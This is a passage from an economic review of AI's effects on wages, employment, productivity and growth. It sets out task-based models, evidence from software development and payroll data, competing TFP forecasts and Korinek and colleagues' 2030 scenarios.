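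These results assume that everyone uses AI, but less skilled workers have so far adopted it more slowly. When Althoff and Reichardt add adoption costs based on current use, average wages rise by only 0.3 percent instead of 28 percent, though the ratio between high and low wages still falls by 15 percent. Their forecast for inequality is therefore much less sensitive to adoption than their forecast for average wages, which depends almost entirely on whether the people who would gain most from AI start using it.

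### When AI learns from the workers it replaces

In most task-based models, displaced workers eventually find other work. Wang and Wong (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment*, reach a bleaker result with a search model, in which it takes time for workers and firms to find each other. In their model, AI learns from the people who use it and makes them more productive, but as it improves, firms more often get the chance to replace a worker with it. The firm and the worker then renegotiate the wage. If no wage would leave both better off than parting, the firm replaces the worker. A firm that keeps its worker can still use the threat of replacement to pay less, so AI can lower wages even in jobs it never takes over.

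With figures for the United States, the model gives a threefold gain in labour productivity and a 23 percent loss of employment, about half of it within five years. The employment figure comes from a simple balance:

growth of AI capability = (learning rate × share of people employed) − rate of decay

AI stops improving once it has replaced so many workers that what it learns from the remaining ones only offsets the decay in its abilities. Wang and Wong set the decay rate at 0.462 a year and the learning rate at 0.632, so employment falls from 95 percent of the workforce and settles at 73 percent (0.462 ÷ 0.632).

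The decay rate comes from Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The learning rate comes from a setting that engineers use when training neural networks, and commonly used values of this setting differ by a factor of a hundred. Neither is based on observations of how AI learns a job. The paper also mentions an alternative decay rate of 0.489, based on AI's error rates. With this rate, the same division gives employment of 77 percent in the long run, a loss of 19 percent instead of 23. The model shows how high productivity and high unemployment could coexist, but its estimate of job losses is weak evidence about their actual size.

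The same model also allows a much better outcome, in which AI keeps improving and workers become so productive that firms choose not to replace them. Employment then rises slightly, though workers may receive a smaller share of income. Wang and Wong find that, for some plausible parameter values, the economy could reach either outcome, depending on what firms and workers expect.

### Do new tasks have to keep appearing?

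Wang and Wong's model leaves out new tasks, which have historically been important for employment. Farming's share of American employment fell from 35 percent in 1900 to about 1 percent in 2022, according to a Quartz article on Autor's work, but this did not leave a third of the workforce idle. The article quotes Autor as writing that most of today's jobs are "not remnants of historical occupations that have so far escaped automation".

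In a 2024 paper, Autor, Chin, Salomons and Seegmiller measured this new work by tracking the job titles that the Census Bureau adds to its index of occupations. Autor and Thompson found that occupations whose official descriptions gained the most tasks also gained the most new titles, which suggests that the titles reflect real changes in work.

In a follow-up, *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) find that new work pays a premium because it requires expertise that few people have yet. They trace new work to surges in demand in particular places and periods. For example, the construction of American factories during the Second World War seems to have moved local workers into better-paid and more expert jobs, according to the MIT Stone Center's summary of the paper. The authors think new work helps explain why the labour share held up for so long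 despite automation.

How many new tasks workers need to keep the average wage from falling depends on how much money automation saves. By this reference's calculation, they would need about two new tasks for every three that the $103 machine in the earlier table takes over, one for every eight that the $77 machine takes over, and none for the $54 machine. Korinek and colleagues assume one new task for every two automated in their mildest scenario, one for every four in their main example, and none in their extreme one. The historical studies cannot establish what the ratio will be for AI.

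AI could also learn the new tasks. In 2018, Acemoglu and Restrepo listed programming among the tasks that digital technology was creating for people, and coding agents now do much of it. New tasks support the labour share only while people perform them. Suppose that new tasks making up 1 percent of all work appear each year. If machines take over each task after 40 years, people will at any time be doing new tasks that make up 40 percent of all work. If machines take over after only 4 years, that share falls to 4 percent, and new tasks would have to appear ten times as fast to bring it back to 40 percent.

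Faster learning by AI would also reduce what new work pays. The wage premium that Autor and colleagues find for new work exists because other people need time to acquire the expertise. An AI system that learns from the first people to do a task, as in Wang and Wong's model, could end the scarcity of that expertise before many workers had benefited from it.

The average wage can still rise without any new tasks. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, it rises by 9.7 percent because the savings from automation are large and investors supply a lot of extra capital. The labour share falls to 45 percent, so workers earn more per hour on average but receive a much smaller share of a larger economy. The average wage can keep rising only if people keep some essential tasks that machines cannot do more cheaply.

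## What does the evidence show so far?

By late 2026, AI had produced large gains in single tasks, smaller gains in finished products and little visible change in national productivity. The evidence on single tasks is the most reliable, because researchers can randomly choose who gets an AI tool and compare the two groups. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites controlled experiments in which programmers finished isolated tasks 21 to 56 percent faster with AI, and a 2025 field study in which AI slowed experienced programmers by 19 percent. But experiments on single tasks cannot show whether a firm produces more, or whether it pays or employs people differently.

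### How people use AI

Use of Anthropic's chat site has shifted slightly from automation toward augmentation. Anthropic reported that the augmented share of conversations rose from 47 to 52 percent between August and November 2025, while the automated share fell from 49 to 45 percent. The trade publication PPC Land reported that the augmented share had reached 53 percent by February 2026.

Businesses that connect to Claude through its programming interface automate more, but Anthropic (2026) found that the automated share of their use had also fallen sharply by February. Part of that fall may come from how Anthropic counts tasks, because Claude Code makes up much of this traffic and splits one coding job into many small calls, which Anthropic labels as separate tasks.

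Even an accurate split between augmentation and automation on the chat site would be a poor guide to paid work. In February, 42 percent of conversations there were personal and 12 percent were coursework. Coding was also moving from the chat site to the programming interface, where people step in less often, so work done with AI could become more automated overall even while use of the chat site becomes less automated.

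People who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier worked back and forth with it more than newer users did and handed over whole tasks less often. Their conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often, or 3 to 4 points after Anthropic controlled for differences such as the type of task. If practice explains this gap, the finding supports the model by Agrawal and colleagues, in which the gain from AI depends on how many people know how to use it. But Claude itself judged which conversations succeeded, and people who got little from it may have stopped using it before six months.

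In a survey of about 9,700 users that Anthropic began in April 2026, 86 percent reported working faster with AI. Those who used Claude in the most automated way were the most optimistic about their future pay, but this may be because people who like AI are more willing to hand tasks over to it. The respondents are also far from typical, since about 30 percent work in computing and mathematics, compared with 4 percent of American workers.

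### What AI can finish alone

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring automation as growth models define it. AI agents attempt freelance projects that clients paid professionals to do, and the score is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent, and that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21 percent.

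An AI agent that fails more often than it succeeds can still save money. Suppose a client would pay a freelancer $600 for a project. Trying AI first costs $80, mostly for the client's time writing instructions and checking the result, and if it fails, the client hires the freelancer. The average cost is then $80 plus the chance of failure times $600.

| Success rate of AI | Average cost of a $600 project |
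|---|---|
| 2.5 percent | $665 |
| 21 percent | $554 |
| 41.3 percent | $432 |

In this example, trying AI first becomes worthwhile once the success rate passes about 13 percent, so the client would not have used the best agent of October 2025 but would use any of the three later models. The calculation assumes that the client can tell good work from bad. A client who has to pay an expert to check the work would need a much higher success rate.

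The score measures performance on freelance projects, which have a defined product and a client who has already decided what to ask for. Most jobs also include tasks that nobody would hand to a freelancer, such as deciding which projects are worth doing, so the score does not mean that AI has automated 41 percent of remote work.

### From code to finished software

Software development is a good place to see what happens after AI speeds up a task, because programmers' tools record each stage of production. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the product.

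He and colleagues followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, so output by this measure slightly more than doubled. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines of code, which suggests that developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

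AI may have caused only part of the increase. To isolate its effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to coworkers whose use did not change in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46 percent. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, gave average gains of 14 and 18 percent, and neither result is statistically secure. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output while light users gained nothing, but this may be because productive developers use AI more. Since the developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, the study is good evidence that AI raised output but weaker evidence of how much.

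The extra code also had to be reviewed. The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. The company filled the gap mostly with AI reviewers, which went from checking about 19 percent of pull requests to 84 percent. People reviewed 68 percent of pull requests, down from 89 percent, and left written comments on 21 percent, down from 39 percent. Developers did not reverse changes more often than before, though software design problems can take years to appear. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, and He and colleagues regard its results as an upper bound for the industry.

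Merged code is only an intermediate product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code, through to the release of finished software. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year might have been using AI privately.

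The researchers studied three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. Together these raised the number of commits (saved sets of code changes) by 180 percent and the number of projects developers worked on by 50 percent. Releases rose by 30 percent, but this figure covers only the first two generations because agents that work alone cannot release software, as Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article for MIT Sloan. Those two generations raised commits by 140 percent. The gap between code written and software released is even larger for agents that work alongside the developer, which raised lines of code by 741 percent, pull requests by 65 percent, and releases by 20 percent.

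Demirer, Musolff and Yang explain the pattern with weak links. Each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort, such as reviewing a change or deciding whether a product is ready. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, lower than the 0.5 that Korinek and colleagues use across tasks. If a stage depends equally on incoming code and human effort, and the effort stays fixed, an elasticity of 0.25 implies that doubling the code raises output by 21 percent and that even unlimited code would raise it by only 26 percent. At an elasticity of 0.5, doubling the code would raise output by 33 percent.

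The bottleneck may ease because developers can shift time from writing code to reviewing it, and AI can do some of the reviewing, as it did at the software company. The estimate of 0.25 also holds only if bottlenecks are why releases lag behind code. Developers might instead be putting more into each release, or using AI for experiments they never meant to release. And the elasticity between stages of software production may differ from the elasticity across all tasks in an economy.

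The number of new apps in four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, has grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not. Demirer, Musolff and Yang cannot tell whether the additional apps are poor or whether people need more time to find them. Either way, consumers have so far gained much less from the extra code than one would expect from its volume.

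*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar limit within the company. By August 2026, AI agents that staff used interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Staff wrote more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts per person. But even for employees in non-technical jobs, reading everything their agents produced would have taken half the working week, so they began building tools to monitor the agents instead. AI has automated much of the work at Anthropic, and checking that work has become the weak link described earlier.

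### Wages and jobs

If augmentation raises wages and automation lowers them, wages might differ between occupations depending on how AI is used in them. Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns (2025) tested this in *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks*, a working paper from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth. They matched conversations with Claude to the tasks of 415 occupations and compared each occupation's exposure to augmenting and automating use with wages in a 2024 survey, controlling for job content and workers' characteristics. A 1 percent increase in exposure to augmenting use was associated with 2.5 percent higher wages, and a 1 percent increase in exposure to automating use with 2.3 percent lower wages.

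Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns describe these results as effects of AI on wages, but their data show only a correlation. The wages are from 2024 and the conversations are from a dataset Anthropic released in March 2025, so employers had set most of this pay before the conversations took place. Software developers and university teachers, for example, use Claude mostly as a collaborator, but they were well paid before chatbots existed.

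The estimates are also so large that they are hard to believe. Taken literally, they imply that an occupation with twice as much augmenting exposure, and the same automating exposure, would pay more than five times as much. Occupations with a lot of one kind of exposure tend to have a lot of the other, and when two measures are this closely related, a regression can easily give them large coefficients with opposite signs. The study is therefore weak evidence for the theory, even though its results have the signs the theory predicts.

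Data that follow employment over time are more informative. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover millions of American workers up to June 2026. It finds no sign that AI has displaced workers across the whole economy. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI is 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed occupations. For example, if employment of the less exposed group had grown from 100 to 110, employment of the exposed group would have gone from 100 to about 89. More experienced workers show no comparable gap.

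In data up to September 2025, the decline in entry-level jobs appeared where people mostly use AI to automate work, but not where they mostly use it to augment work. The displacement models predict this pattern, although the distinction between automating and augmenting is again based on conversations with Claude.

Something other than AI could explain part of the gap. Technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022, and hiring freezes affect young people first. Comparing young and older workers in the same occupations does not rule this out, because most older workers already have jobs. However, a single shock in 2022 fits less well with Brynjolfsson and colleagues' finding that the gap has widened steadily since August 2025. AI is a plausible cause of at least some of the gap, but the payroll data alone are not enough to determine how much.

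Other evidence also points to reduced hiring rather than dismissals. Massenkoff and McCrory, two economists at Anthropic, found no systematic rise in unemployment in the most exposed occupations but tentative signs of slower hiring at ages 22 to 25, as TechInformed reported. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but less hiring. Junior posts have also become a smaller share of Anthropic's own technical openings. None of these studies is independent of Anthropic, which sells Claude, and firms that buy Claude are not a random sample of employers.

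A fall in junior hiring fits Autor and Thompson's theory that automating the easier tasks of an occupation shuts out people who cannot yet do the harder ones. If the theory explains the fall, the pay of experienced workers in these occupations should also rise, but employment figures don't measure pay.

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found that chatbots had almost no effect on pay or hours in Denmark. They linked surveys about chatbot use to official records, and compared changes in earnings and hours between workers and workplaces that adopted chatbots and those that did not. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, describes surveys from late 2023 and 2024 that covered 25,000 workers and 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI. Two years after the launch of ChatGPT, Humlum and Vestergaard could rule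 out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 2 percent.

Work had changed more than pay. Employers gave people new tasks in producing content, overseeing AI and fitting it into existing systems, which is an early case of reinstatement. Some adopters moved into better-paid occupations where chatbots are more useful, but Humlum and Vestergaard found that too few did so to raise average earnings.

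The Danish and American results are compatible. The Danish estimates cover the first two years of chatbots, before agents became common, while much of the American gap opened later. An average across all ages can also hide a fall in jobs for people in their early twenties, because they make up a small part of the workforce. The Danish study is strong evidence that chatbots had little effect on average pay by the end of 2024, but it does not cover the effects of agents since then.

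### Productivity, investment and the labour share

Productivity growth in the United States has not sped up. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026) that output per hour rose 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter, which is at the low end of its range over the past two years. AI may still have had an effect, because economists would expect only a small one by now. Korinek and colleagues calculate a 0.3 percent gain in total factor productivity from AI up to mid-2026, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year since ChatGPT appeared. Ordinary swings in productivity growth are many times larger.

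Spending on AI, by contrast, is already large enough to affect GDP. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that building data centres has so far raised American GDP by about 0.3 percent, or about 0.6 percent including the effect of the stock market boom that came with it. He calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

AI investment adds much less to GDP than companies spend, because most of the money goes on imports. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $70 million on imported chips and equipment. Investment rises by $100 million, but statisticians subtract the imports because other countries produced them, so GDP rises by $30 million. It rises by less if the builders and electricians would otherwise have worked on something else.

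None of that $30 million is evidence that AI makes anyone more productive. Building the data centre would have added the same amount to GDP even if nobody ever used it. Once it opens, its output counts towards GDP, but its chips and buildings also count as capital inputs. If customers pay just enough to cover the cost of that capital, and gain no more than they pay, output and inputs rise together and TFP stays the same. TFP rises only by what AI saves its users beyond what they pay for it, however much the data centre cost to build.

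Output per hour rose by 2.1 percent, but it also rises when workers have more capital, so an increase during an investment boom would not prove that AI was saving resources.

The statistics may also understate AI's effects so far. GDP leaves out most of the value of free personal use, and firms spend many hours learning to use AI before they see a return. He and colleagues point out that the computer investments of the 1970s to 1990s raised productivity only when firms also reorganised work and trained people in new skills. The same could be true of AI, but such a delay would look the same in the data as AI never raising productivity.

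The US labour share has fallen to a record low. Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, December 2026). 2026 is on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The figure is lower than the conventional 60 percent partly because it excludes self-employed people's earnings.

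Automation lowers the labour share in the models, but AI can explain only a small part of the decline so far. The equations of Korinek and colleagues give a fall of less than half a percentage point, using their mid-2026 values and assuming that half of AI-performed instances are automated. Higher profit margins, or growth in industries that employ few people, would also lower the share. If AI were the main cause, the share should have fallen most in the industries that use AI to automate the most work. The national figure alone is not enough to test this.

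## How much growth do forecasts for the next decade expect, and why do they differ?

Forecasts of how much AI will add to productivity growth in the coming years range from less than 0.1 to about 2 percentage points a year. Many of them use the formula derived from Hulten's theorem above, which multiplies the share of work that AI can affect, the share of that work for which firms use it, the saving on each use and the labour share of income. These forecasts differ because economists choose different values for the four inputs.

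### One formula, two answers

Acemoglu (2025), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, expects very little. He assumes that AI can affect tasks worth 20 percent of GDP, that firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of these within ten years, and that it will cut labour costs by 27 percent each time. AI saves on labour rather than capital, so he also multiplies by a labour share of 53.5 percent:

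TFP gain over ten years = 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, or 0.66 percent

This comes to about 0.07 percentage points a year. Firms would end up using AI for less than 5 percent of the economy's work.

Acemoglu regards 0.66 percent as an upper limit because the experiments behind the 27 percent tested work such as writing and customer service, where good results are fairly easy to recognize. Other tasks depend more on context and have no clear measure of success, so AI has more trouble learning them. When Acemoglu assumes that savings on these harder tasks are a quarter as large, the gain falls to 0.53 percent. Including the extra investment, he puts the increase in GDP at 0.93 to 1.16 percent over the ten years, or at most 1.56 percent if investment responds as it did to earlier kinds of automation.

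Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put larger numbers into the formula and get a gain ten times as large, 6.8 percent over ten years. They also estimate the gain by comparing AI with past technological revolutions, and get 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year.

The inputs below come from the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online tool for comparing forecasts. The last column gives Korinek and colleagues' three sets of assumptions for 2030, with savings converted from logarithms to percentages.

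| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work AI can affect | 20 percent | 60 percent | 20, 30 or 50 percent |
| Share of that work done with AI | 23 percent | 50 percent | 20, 40 or 60 percent |
| Cost saving | 27 percent | 40 percent | 26, 36 or 55 percent |
| Labour share | 53.5 percent | 57 percent | 60 percent |
| Total TFP gain | 0.66 percent in 10 years | 6.8 percent in 10 years | 0.7, 3.1 or 13.4 percent in 6 years |
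| TFP gain per year, in points | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.12, 0.51 or 2.10 |

If Acemoglu replaced one of his inputs with Aghion and Bunel's, his estimated gain would rise from 0.66 percent to 2.0 percent using their share of work AI can affect, 1.4 percent using their figure for profitable use, or 1.0 percent using their saving. Their own estimate is 6.8 percent because the formula multiplies the inputs, which compounds moderate disagreements about each one. Aghion and Bunel's later column, *What AI means for growth and jobs*, uses the same formula and gives a range from 0.07 points a year, which matches Acemoglu's estimate, to 1.24 points, depending on how they read the evidence.

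### Which inputs newer evidence has overtaken

Acemoglu's estimate that AI could affect 20 percent of work over a decade now looks too low. According to Korinek and colleagues, tasks for which people used Claude at work already made up 14 percent of working time in late 2025, and 22 percent in cognitive occupations. That measure gives only half weight to tasks where Claude assists a person and leaves out other companies' AI.

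Aghion and Bunel's 60 percent may be closer to what AI will be able to do. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) traces their estimates to ratings of the tasks that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, could perform with extra software built around it. Firms now widely use coding agents, which are software of this kind.

The 27 percent saving has held up better. Korinek and colleagues start from a 30 percent cut in cost (0.35 in logarithms). Data from conversations with Claude suggest a much larger saving. *AI Economics* (2026) reports that Anthropic used these data in the same framework and estimated 0.7 to 1.8 points of productivity growth a year. But people choose which tasks to bring to Claude, and probably choose those where it saves them the most time.

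Aghion and Bunel may also underestimate the effect of their 40 percent saving. A worker who needs 40 percent less time for a task can do 67 percent more of it in an hour. If Aghion and Bunel measured the saving in logarithms, as Korinek and colleagues do, it would be 0.51 instead of 0.40, and their estimated TFP gain would be 8.7 percent instead of 6.8 percent.

How widely firms will use AI is the hardest input to judge. Acemoglu took his 23 percent from research on computer vision, where a firm often had to pay for a system trained for one task. General-purpose models cost much less to set up, so his figure could prove too low as well. But use is still limited. In late 2025, 18 percent of American firms used AI, or 32 percent when weighted by employment, and most of these firms used it for only some of their work. Korinek and colleagues therefore put use in mid-2026 at only about 10 percent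 of instances.

With these newer inputs, the formula gives the 0.3 percent TFP gain up to mid-2026 mentioned earlier. This figure is calculated rather than measured, but it is already nearly half the gain Acemoglu expects over a whole decade. His forecast therefore seems too low, since AI's contribution would have to slow down sharply for it to come true. Aghion and Bunel's average of 0.7 points a year would have produced well over 1 percent by now, but their forecast could still be right because adoption of a new technology often starts slowly and then speeds up.

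Several other estimates are close to Aghion and Bunel's. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, project gains for 65 American industries and conclude that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the next decade. Karger and colleagues cite the same economists' 2024 estimate of 0.25 to 0.6 points. The gains are largest in knowledge-intensive services and smallest in manual work. Uneven gains can reduce the total gain through the Baumol effect, in which industries with slow productivity growth take up a growing share of spending.

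The economist Jonathan Haskel bases his estimate on investment in software, data and research instead of on tasks. In a 2026 talk abstract published by MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute, he estimates that AI will add as much as 1 percentage point to annual growth in output per worker-hour in the United States, but only about 0.3 points in Europe.

Most of these annual figures spread a one-time increase in the level of output over a chosen period. The MIT Stone Center warns that its growth rates do not apply after that period ends.

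### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues use the formula in a larger model that also covers investment and the search for new jobs. They present three scenarios, not forecasts, and assign no probabilities to them, so the middle scenario is not their best guess. They say nobody can yet rule out any of the scenarios.

| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | | |
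| Tasks AI affects | – | 20 percent | 30 percent | 50 percent |
| Instances of those tasks done with AI | – | 20 percent | 40 percent | 60 percent |
| Cost saving per instance | – | 26 percent | 36 percent | 55 percent |
| AI-performed instances that are automated | – | 50 percent | 75 percent | 90 percent |
| New tasks per 100 automated | – | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| **Results in 2030** | | | | |
| GDP relative to no AI | – | +1.6 percent | +8.3 percent | +32.4 percent |
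| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0 percent | 2.4 percent | 5.4 percent | 15.4 percent |
| Labour share | 60.0 percent | 59.4 percent | 56.1 percent | 45.2 percent |
| Wages in cognitive occupations, relative to no AI | – | +0.4 percent | −0.3 percent | −11.5 percent |
| Wages in other occupations, relative to no AI | – | +1.1 percent | +5.9 percent | +33.6 percent |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8 percent | 3.9 percent | 4.6 percent | 11.9 percent |
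| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9 percent | 2.9 percent | 4.5 percent | 17.9 percent |

The first three inputs (with the saving in logarithms) are 2.5, 3 and 2.7 times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, so their product is 20 times as large. In Anthropic's interactive version of the model, *What will our economic future look like?*, American GDP in 2030 would be $34.1 trillion in the modest scenario, $36.3 trillion in the substantial one and $44.4 trillion in the extreme one, in 2025 dollars.

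In the extreme scenario, all workers together earn 0.5 percent more than they would without AI, while capital owners earn 81 percent more. It would take a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined, to keep cognitive workers' income as high as it would be without AI.

The growth rates in the table cover only the last year before 2030, when AI use is spreading fastest. By this reference's calculation, growth over the five years to 2030 averages about 2.3 percent in the modest scenario, 3.6 percent in the substantial and 7.6 percent in the extreme. Growth of 15 percent could not last long under these assumptions. The cognitive occupations employ 62 percent of workers, and in the extreme scenario AI does almost half of their work by 2030. Once AI did nearly all of that work, only larger savings could keep growth above normal.

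The scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026 and differ little before 2028, so current data help little in choosing between them. Korinek told Axios, in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, that the next year or two should show how quickly AI's abilities, use and productivity gains are growing.

Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because their model leaves out advances in robotics, which could raise growth further. They also leave out catastrophic risks from AI, so their scenario with the fastest progress shows the gains in output but not the risk of disaster. They don't include recessions or financial crises either, though mass layoffs or a collapse in AI investment could cause them.

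Some economists who reviewed the model considered its extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought its modest one understated what the data already show. More than one argued that AI could speed up technological progress much more than the model allows. Even in the extreme scenario, faster research adds only 0.6 percent to the stock of ideas by 2030, partly because new ideas don't improve AI in the model.

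### What is the extra output for?

In *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), Diane Coyle objects that most economic studies of AI estimate how much more people could produce, but few examine what people would want the extra output for. In her view, growth comes from meeting people's needs, and a problem stops being a source of growth once technology has solved it.

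Coyle's main example is artificial light. In the mid-nineteenth century, people had to work about three hours to buy an hour of good reading light. By the late twentieth century, they had to work less than half a second, a more than 20,000-fold drop. Yet electricity generation is now only about 2 percent of British GDP, and printing, which was just as revolutionary, is 0.5 percent. Coyle expects AI's share of GDP to shrink too as AI becomes cheap, while people spend more on things that depend on human relationships and trust.

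The models include part of this argument, because with an elasticity of substitution below one, a task's share of spending falls as it becomes cheaper. But they combine all tasks into a single final product and assume that people always want more of it. That assumption can be wrong for a particular product, as with the new apps described earlier, which have multiplied without any rise in total use. Coyle gives no growth estimate, and her argument could support a higher or a lower one. AI that helped cure a common disease would meet a need that people value highly, whereas AI that mostly produced more text and software might add little.

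Some extra output may do harm. Acemoglu points out that new tasks created by AI, such as designing algorithms for online manipulation, can have negative social value. This work would count towards GDP even if it left people worse off.

### What the public and economists expect

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. They asked what AI would be able to do by 2030, how much people would use it, how much time it would save, how often it would work alone and how long displaced workers would need to find a job in a new occupation. They then ran each person's answers through the model instead of asking for growth forecasts.

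The median result is close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6 percent higher than without AI and growth of 5.3 percent in the year to 2030. For the middle half of respondents, the GDP gain ranges from 3 to 19 percent. Respondents disagreed widely about the inputs. About 30 percent expected AI to save no time even on tasks suited to it, while 49 percent expected it to cut the time at least in half. Thirty-nine percent expected AI to make a Nobel-level scientific discovery by 2030, and 40 percent said it never would.

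The match with the substantial scenario is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because Korinek and colleagues took the supply of capital and the number of new tasks from that scenario. They had not asked respondents about either. The results also cover only the 3,259 people who answered all five questions.

Economists expect much less growth, even from very capable AI. Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with highly accurate records and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median economist expected American GDP to grow by 2.5 percent a year both up to 2030 and in the late 2040s. Most official and private forecasts put growth up to 2030 at about 2 percent a year.

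The survey also included a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and robots can work in any home or factory. Economists gave it a 14 percent chance on average. In that scenario, the median economist expected growth of 3.3 percent a year up to 2030 and 3.5 percent in the late 2040s, with an 80 percent chance that the later figure would be between 1 and 7 percent. The median AI expert expected 5.3 percent in the late 2040s.

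The AI in this scenario is more capable than in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, which has no advanced robots. Yet economists expect less than half as much growth from it up to 2030. They mostly attributed this to slow adoption, since electricity and personal computers took decades to noticeably raise productivity. Many also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. The extreme scenario instead assumes that by 2030 firms will use AI for 60 percent of the work it can affect.

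Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about long-run growth mainly because they disagree about what very capable AI would do to the economy, rather than about how soon it will arrive. Economists in general are divided even when they aren't asked for a numerical forecast. In the Clark Center's *AI and Growth* poll, 46 percent of American respondents, weighted by confidence, agreed that AI would substantially raise the growth of income per person over ten years, and 47 percent were uncertain.

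Some answers in the survey by Karger and colleagues may already be out of date. Economists gave a 39 percent chance to a "slow" scenario, in which AI in 2030 can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. By November 2026, the best AI agent matched professionals on 41 percent of the more varied projects in the Remote Labor Index. The sample is also small, because only about 3 percent of the experts the researchers contacted completed the survey.

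The respondents with the highest growth forecasts often expected AI to bring major scientific breakthroughs, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Acemoglu's formula leaves out such breakthroughs because it includes only what AI saves on work that people already do.

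## How fast can growth become while some tasks still need people?

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Growth did not speed up even as electricity, engines, transistors and the internet changed most kinds of work and machines took over many tasks that people used to do. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s.

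In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones (2026) thinks AI could raise growth well above 2 percent, but he expects weak links to delay this. Past inventions improved some tasks enormously, but output also depended on essential tasks that improved slowly. In slides for a talk on the essay, Jones adds the more pessimistic possibility that the great inventions only kept growth from falling, and that AI will only do the same for a while longer.

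### Zeira's model

Zeira's model, as mentioned earlier, predicts that growing automation raises growth. In the simple version that Aghion and colleagues use, output is the product of all tasks, each raised to a power that reflects its importance. One unit of labour produces one unit of a task, and once machines can do the task, one unit of capital can produce it instead. For the economy as a whole, this gives:

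output = A × K^α × L^(1 − α)

K is capital, L is labour and A is general productivity. The exponent α is the combined importance of the automated tasks, and it also equals the capital share. If the economy invests a constant fraction of its output, output per person grows in the long run at this rate:

growth = growth of A ÷ (1 − α)

The division by 1 − α comes from investment. When A rises by 1 percent, output rises by 1 percent and the economy invests more. The extra capital raises output by a further α percent, part of which is also invested, and so on. The total rise in output is 1 + α + α² + … percent, which equals 1 ÷ (1 − α) percent. If A grows by 1.2 percent a year, output per person grows by 2 percent a year when α is 0.4, by 3 percent when it is 0.6 and by 6 percent when it is 0.8.

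Growth and the capital share were both roughly constant for most of the twentieth century, a pattern that the economist Nicholas Kaldor described in 1961. Zeira's simple model implies that both should have risen, because it sets σ, the elasticity of substitution across tasks, at one. At that value, enough progress on automated tasks can make up for any lack of progress on the others.

### Baumol's cost disease

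Aghion and colleagues keep the automation but let σ fall below one. They build on the Baumol effect, which William Baumol described in 1967. As food becomes cheaper relative to nursing, for example, people spend a smaller share of their income on food and a larger share on nursing. Slow improvement in nursing then has a larger effect on the growth of the whole economy. Economists also call this Baumol's cost disease, and weak links are the same problem at the level of tasks.

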